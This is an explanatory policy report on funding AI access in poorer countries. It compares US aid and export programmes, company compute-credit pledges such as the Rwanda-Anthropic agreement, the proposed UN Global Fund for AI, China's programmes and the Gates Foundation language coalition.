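The largest recent State Department notice with AI assistance in its title is for this group. The U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026) offers about $50 million, five times the partnership's $10 million. The money comes from a fund for technology security and chip supply chains, and the department's economic affairs office, not its cyberspace bureau, runs the project. The winning applicant is to build a system, first for Panama, that checks where chips, minerals and other AI-related cargo come from. Software would compare customs declarations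 with X-ray images and flag mismatches, and shippers with a good record would get faster clearance.

Panama's customs officers would receive training and a useful tool, but the project would not give local developers computing power or datasets. The 21 priority countries and economies include Japan, Norway, Qatar and the United Kingdom. None is in Africa or among the world's poorest. Applications closed on 20 August 2026, and the department expected work to begin at the end of September. No winner has been publicly identified.

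### The administration's case for exports

In its notices, the administration argues for selling technology instead of giving it away. It says Chinese equipment is cheap because China subsidises it, and a government that would prefer another supplier may lack the staff to choose, import and install the alternative. Aid can help that government make its first purchase. If its officials learn to buy and maintain the technology, the government can pay for it afterwards, and American firms gain a lasting customer. In the Pax Silica notice, the department also promises billions of dollars in deals and thousands of American jobs, and it wants public money to attract private and allied investment.

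The argument has some force against a scheme based on free credits, because neither the department nor the companies said at the launch who would pay the bills once the credits ran out. TECHGATE's contractor has to estimate such bills in advance and fit them to the local budget, but this works only if the recipient government can eventually pay.

In November 2025 the State Department agreed to pay Zipline, a California company that uses AI to help deliver medical supplies, up to $150 million to expand in Africa. The money depends on African governments signing contracts worth $400 million. Okolo doubts that they can afford to, because debt already limits what many of them spend on health care.

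Some critics accept the aim of promoting American technology but think sales alone will not achieve it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned in *The Hard Part Won't Be Exporting US AI* (2025) that the export offer could treat countries as clients and as pieces in a rivalry with China. It argued that many of these countries want help building their own capacity and applying AI to their own problems, and know they can look elsewhere.

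Okolo made a similar complaint in January 2026, writing that the United States had paid for infrastructure but largely neglected training and local research. Two months later the cyberspace bureau published the FAIIA notice, which offers training, though mostly to government officials. Its budget is less than a tenth of the Pax Silica project's.

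## Is a company pledge a good way to widen access to AI?

A company pledge is a good way to let people try an AI tool, but a poor way to fund a service that patients or pupils come to depend on. A well-run public fund would be better for that, but the one the United Nations has proposed had no known money in late 2026, two years after the partnership's launch.

### The case for pledges

Companies can widen access quickly because they already own the leading models and the data centres that run them. To give a nonprofit access, a company only has to open an account and waive the charges. A government that wants its own data centre must first find land, electricity, chips and a lender. Speed matters most to small teams, such as the two-person government team in Uganda that Anthropic's Sarah Heck imagined at the launch. Free credits would let such a team build a trial version, count its mistakes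 and show a donor the results, instead of having to raise money for an untested idea.

SIIA, which represents three of the companies, praised the partnership as "a new form of public-private partnership" and a "great first step". The UN Secretary-General, who has no such tie to the companies and wants a public fund, also sees some role for company contributions. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers by AI capacity. In the lowest two, returns are usually too low to attract enough private investment. The report suggests that the most workable start for these countries may be a little local computing power supplemented by cloud services. It also lists compute credits among the gifts that the UN could match with countries that request them.

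Few critics have written about the partnership by name. Okolo did in January 2026, but mainly criticised the government's role. Critics of free credits and training discuss company programmes in general, or other agreements.

### When the credits run out

A month later, Okolo (2026) made the general argument in *Multilateralism* that a company may offer a government low costs for the first couple of years, but the bill can become unaffordable as more people use the system. The government will then have wasted money that it could have spent on pressing social problems. Okolo works for the UN office that leads the work on financing options, so is not a neutral party.

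Some illustrative figures show how this could happen. Suppose a health service receives $50,000 of access to a model and uses $4,000 of it a month. The credits last twelve and a half months. If they expire after a year, the service loses the last $2,000. From then on it has three choices:

- It can pay the full price, $48,000 a year at the same level of use.
- It can change the service by moving to a cheaper or open model, or by letting the model answer fewer questions.
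- It can close.

The calculation is based on level use. If use grows by 10 per cent a month, the credits run out halfway through the ninth month, when the bill is more than $8,500 a month. A growing service therefore has less time to find a sponsor and needs one that can pay more.

The staff could change supplier, but they would have to rewrite their instructions to the model and check again that its medical answers are safe in every language they use. *An Open Door*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that an open model would avoid this dependence. The staff would still have to pay for computing.

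The best reply is that a trial can be worth having even if it ends. A team that learns in a year that its idea does not work has lost little, and a team with good results has something to show a health ministry. A team can also prepare for the end of the trial by keeping its own records and test questions, and by building software that works with more than one model. This defence is convincing for experiments, but much weaker once thousands of mothers rely on the answers, unless someone has agreed in advance to pay after the first year.

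### Who chooses the projects and sets the price

A company that makes an in-kind pledge decides who qualifies, which product they get and what the gift is worth. A four-year commitment by Anthropic and the Gates Foundation shows why the valuation matters. Anthropic's half is Claude credits and support from its technical staff, according to Dastin of Reuters, while the foundation provides grants, programme design and expertise. The two halves count equally in the total, but only the grant money could be spent on other needs, such as a nurse's salary or an electricity bill.

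Defenders can answer that foundations and aid agencies also choose their projects, and that a company's engineers may know best what its model can do. The stated price also matters less to a clinic with a working tool than to someone comparing pledges. A government can bargain over the terms or refuse the offer, but how much protection that gives depends on what the government can find out and what other offers it has.

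Rwanda negotiated a three-year memorandum with Anthropic, signed in February 2026. Neither side presented it as part of the partnership. According to Anthropic (2026), government developers will get Claude, the coding tool Claude Code, API credits and hands-on training. The company will also support the health ministry's work on cervical cancer, malaria and maternal deaths. The memorandum incorporates an earlier education agreement, which included 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators, AI training for public servants and a learning assistant for eight African countries.

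Ayantola Alayande, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, objected that the agreement was about adopting a product rather than building local capacity. Devex's *Is Anthropic building Rwanda’s AI future — or its dependence?* quotes Alayande as calling this "a nice way to put market capture". According to iAfrica's summary of Rest of World's reporting, Alayande also said that the agreement would shift Anthropic's costs of winning users to somebody else, and that many people would be forced to use its technology.

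In *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation defends the agreement as a way to serve national priorities under "strong country ownership". Anthropic's Elizabeth Kelly said the training was meant to let teachers, health workers and public servants use AI safely and independently.

Alayande's criticism is too sweeping in one respect, because developers who learn to build software with Claude can reuse some of those skills with other models. But much of the dispute depends on what Rwanda will pay after three years, who may use its data and how easily it could leave. Devex reported that the parties had not shared the agreement's details, so outsiders cannot tell what those terms are.

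### African governments' worries about dependence

Several African governments share the critics' concern. According to iAfrica, the draft AI policies that Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have published since January 2025 treat reliance on American technology firms as a danger to their security and sovereignty. So did a South African draft, which the government withdrew in April 2026 because AI tools used in the writing had made up some of its citations.

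These governments are asking for better terms, local talent and control over their data. Rachel Adams, who founded the centre where Alayande works, said that digital sovereignty "cannot mean total independence from global AI supply chains" and listed more realistic aims, such as better procurement rules, African language datasets and clearer accountability for foreign suppliers. Company pledges could help with some of these, but free credits do little for any of them unless the recipient can set conditions.

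A country that owns a data centre can still depend on a supplier. Tay PeiChin of the Tony Blair Institute described North African countries that built their own centres and then hired outside firms to manage them. Sharing one centre among several countries would spread the cost. But Hilda Barasa, of the same institute, said that governments find coordination a burden and are always tempted to negotiate alone. A company can exploit this by offering each government a separate deal.

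### Who checks, and what happens after an election

No public body tracks what the partnership's companies have delivered. More broadly, Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Financing the AI Triad* that governments and technology firms have announced large sums for AI in poorer countries with unclear governance and poor coordination. Public donors' pledges can be unclear too. The United Nations found that several recent announcements did not clearly identify where the money would come from.

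A company already knows how many credits it has issued and how many of them customers have used, so it could publish both numbers cheaply. More detailed reporting costs money, and a gift as small as $2,000 of credits may not justify much of it. Better tracking would fix this weakness without replacing company gifts.

The partnership's dependence on one administration is harder to fix. Okolo argues that developing countries need partnerships lasting decades, with funding that survives elections. The aid pause of January 2025 supports this argument. The companies could go on giving credits under any president, but Okolo also notes that they can withdraw or redirect their programmes when their strategy, profits or trade conditions change. A joint pledge spreads the risk only if one side is ready to take over the other's work, and nobody at the launch promised to do so.

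### The chip export rule

The Biden administration's export policy also sat awkwardly with its offer of compute. In January 2025, less than four months after the launch, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced AI chips most developing countries could import. The rule put them in a middle tier, where buyers needed licences and faced caps. Countries under US embargoes or sanctions faced a near-total ban. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, according to CSIS, so the caps never applied. (Okolo's January article wrongly attributes the rule to Trump. It also dates Trump's AI Action Plan, which appeared in July 2025, to that January.)

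The rule and the partnership were technically compatible. A clinic that uses a model over the internet imports no chips, so the US government could subsidise access while restricting exports to keep chips from reaching China. But together the two policies would have made American computing power easier to use remotely and harder to own, which strengthens the objection about dependence. CSIS adds that export controls and high prices could make Chinese suppliers more attractive. Trump kept many of the export controls other than the rule.

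### Public and pooled alternatives

| | The partnership | UN's proposed Global Fund for AI | China's programmes | Gates language coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | US aid budget and eight companies, mostly in kind | Governments and foundations; perhaps technology firms | Chinese government; companies that release open models | Each signatory pays for its own work |
| Who decides | Each giver | Donors, UN bodies and recipients, with independent experts | Chinese government and companies | Each signatory for now; joint governance still to be agreed |
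| Who owns the result | Companies keep the models and machines; users keep what they build | Meant to build national capacity; ownership terms not set | Users can keep and adapt downloaded models | Anyone may use the data released under open licences |
| Who checks | No named body | Independent evaluators, with a yearly public report | No public check found | A secretariat is to track commitments |
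| Money by late 2026 | No known award from the government's $10 million; company spending only partly public | $3 billion target; no known contributions | No published total found | No pooled sum announced |

The idea of a UN fund came from an advisory body of about 32 experts, which reported in September 2024, the month the partnership launched. James Manyika of Google co-chaired the body and also spoke at the launch, so at least one supporter of the partnership did not see company gifts and a public fund as rivals. Capacity Media's *UN experts propose global AI framework to foster equitable development* describes two of the body's proposals: a fund to invest in compute and models, and a network to give researchers around the world computing power and datasets.

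In the Global Digital Compact, adopted that month, UN members asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to pay for such work. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks this request, lists only one milestone, the delivery of a report, and marks it completed.

That report, published in July 2025, proposed a fund of $1 billion to $3 billion to help the least equipped countries over two to four years. The fund would pay for basic computing power, data, skills and models, and for a national strategy to guide their use. One suggested source is a voluntary contribution from technology platforms of 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions, or one to five cents on a $100 purchase. A similar charge on airline tickets has raised over $2.5 billion for global health. But platforms could stop a voluntary contribution at any time, just as they can stop giving credits.

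Progress since then has been slow. Secretary-General António Guterres named a target of $3 billion for the fund in February 2026, UN India reported, but in July he was still promising recommendations for it, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). By then more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for the capacity network. In November participants at a summit in Barbados proposed regional pools of AI chips that governments, businesses and philanthropies would pay for jointly, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so someone else will have to promote the fund.

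Even a fully financed fund might not do better than credits. Velasco and colleagues studied nine global funds, mostly in health and climate, and drew up rules for an AI fund. Under these rules, no contributor would hold more than 20 per cent of the votes, donors would commit money for three to five years at a time, and auditors would make random checks. The partnership had none of these safeguards. But the rules are informed guesses, because the researchers found no published research that systematically compares ways of financing AI capacity in poor countries.

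In 2025, governments, philanthropies and companies launched Current AI with an initial $400 million to support open datasets and tools. Okolo prefers investment in local firms. In December 2024, the US government's development finance agency joined Google and Finland's Finnfund in investing $90 million in Cassava Technologies, an African company. Cassava has since opened an AI data centre in South Africa with Nvidia. The data centre uses American chips, but its African owner can sell computing power to local customers after the original investment is spent.

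China offers developing countries training and diplomatic support. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. China has since held workshops in Shanghai and Beijing for participants from over 40 countries. In 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion in which speakers dismissed the organisation as more about optics than clear commitments. One suggestion was that China had built more capacity abroad by releasing open models.

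Okolo reports that African researchers increasingly use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek because they cost less than American ones. A university that downloads an open model can keep using it even if the developer changes its plans, but it can't use credits after they expire. But Chinese help can create dependence too. CSIS warns about surveillance and reliance on Chinese systems and workers.

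### The language coalition

The Gates Foundation's coalition works on local data, the aim that the partnership funded least. Sixty organisations joined in September 2026. Within five years, they want an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages AI serves badly to be able to use it in their own language and voice. The foundation warns, for example, that if a pregnant Malawian woman says her waters have broken, a model could translate this as saying she has thrown away water.

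The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI's charitable foundation among the signatories, but not IBM or Meta. Unlike the partnership, the coalition has members from the countries it hopes to help, including a Senegalese ministry, Ethiopia's AI institute and the African language group Masakhane.

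The plan is still a collection of separate pledges, but it improves on the partnership in two ways. Open licences would let any developer use the data, whichever company's model they prefer. A secretariat will also track each signatory's commitments, according to Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, and the foundation may nudge members to fill gaps. The signatories have promised to report their progress, but they have given themselves a year to work out the coalition's structure. The foundation has separately committed $1 billion to AI for health, education and farming, but has not said how much of that will go to languages.

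### The US position on the UN

The Trump administration opposes UN governance of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" at the Security Council. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that the administration expects international bodies to produce burdensome rules and give China influence. The administration would rather set standards by spreading American technology, which is the purpose of its export programme.

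In consultations before the UN's first full dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in July 2026, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser to the dialogue, but in September Kratsios told the Security Council that international discussion "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

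A voluntary fund to buy computing power and train people would not have to govern AI, so this position does not rule out an American contribution. But the administration has not announced one, and its preference for exports makes one unlikely. American companies could contribute without their government. Microsoft and Meta took part in the 2025 launch of the UN dialogue, which the US government did not attend.
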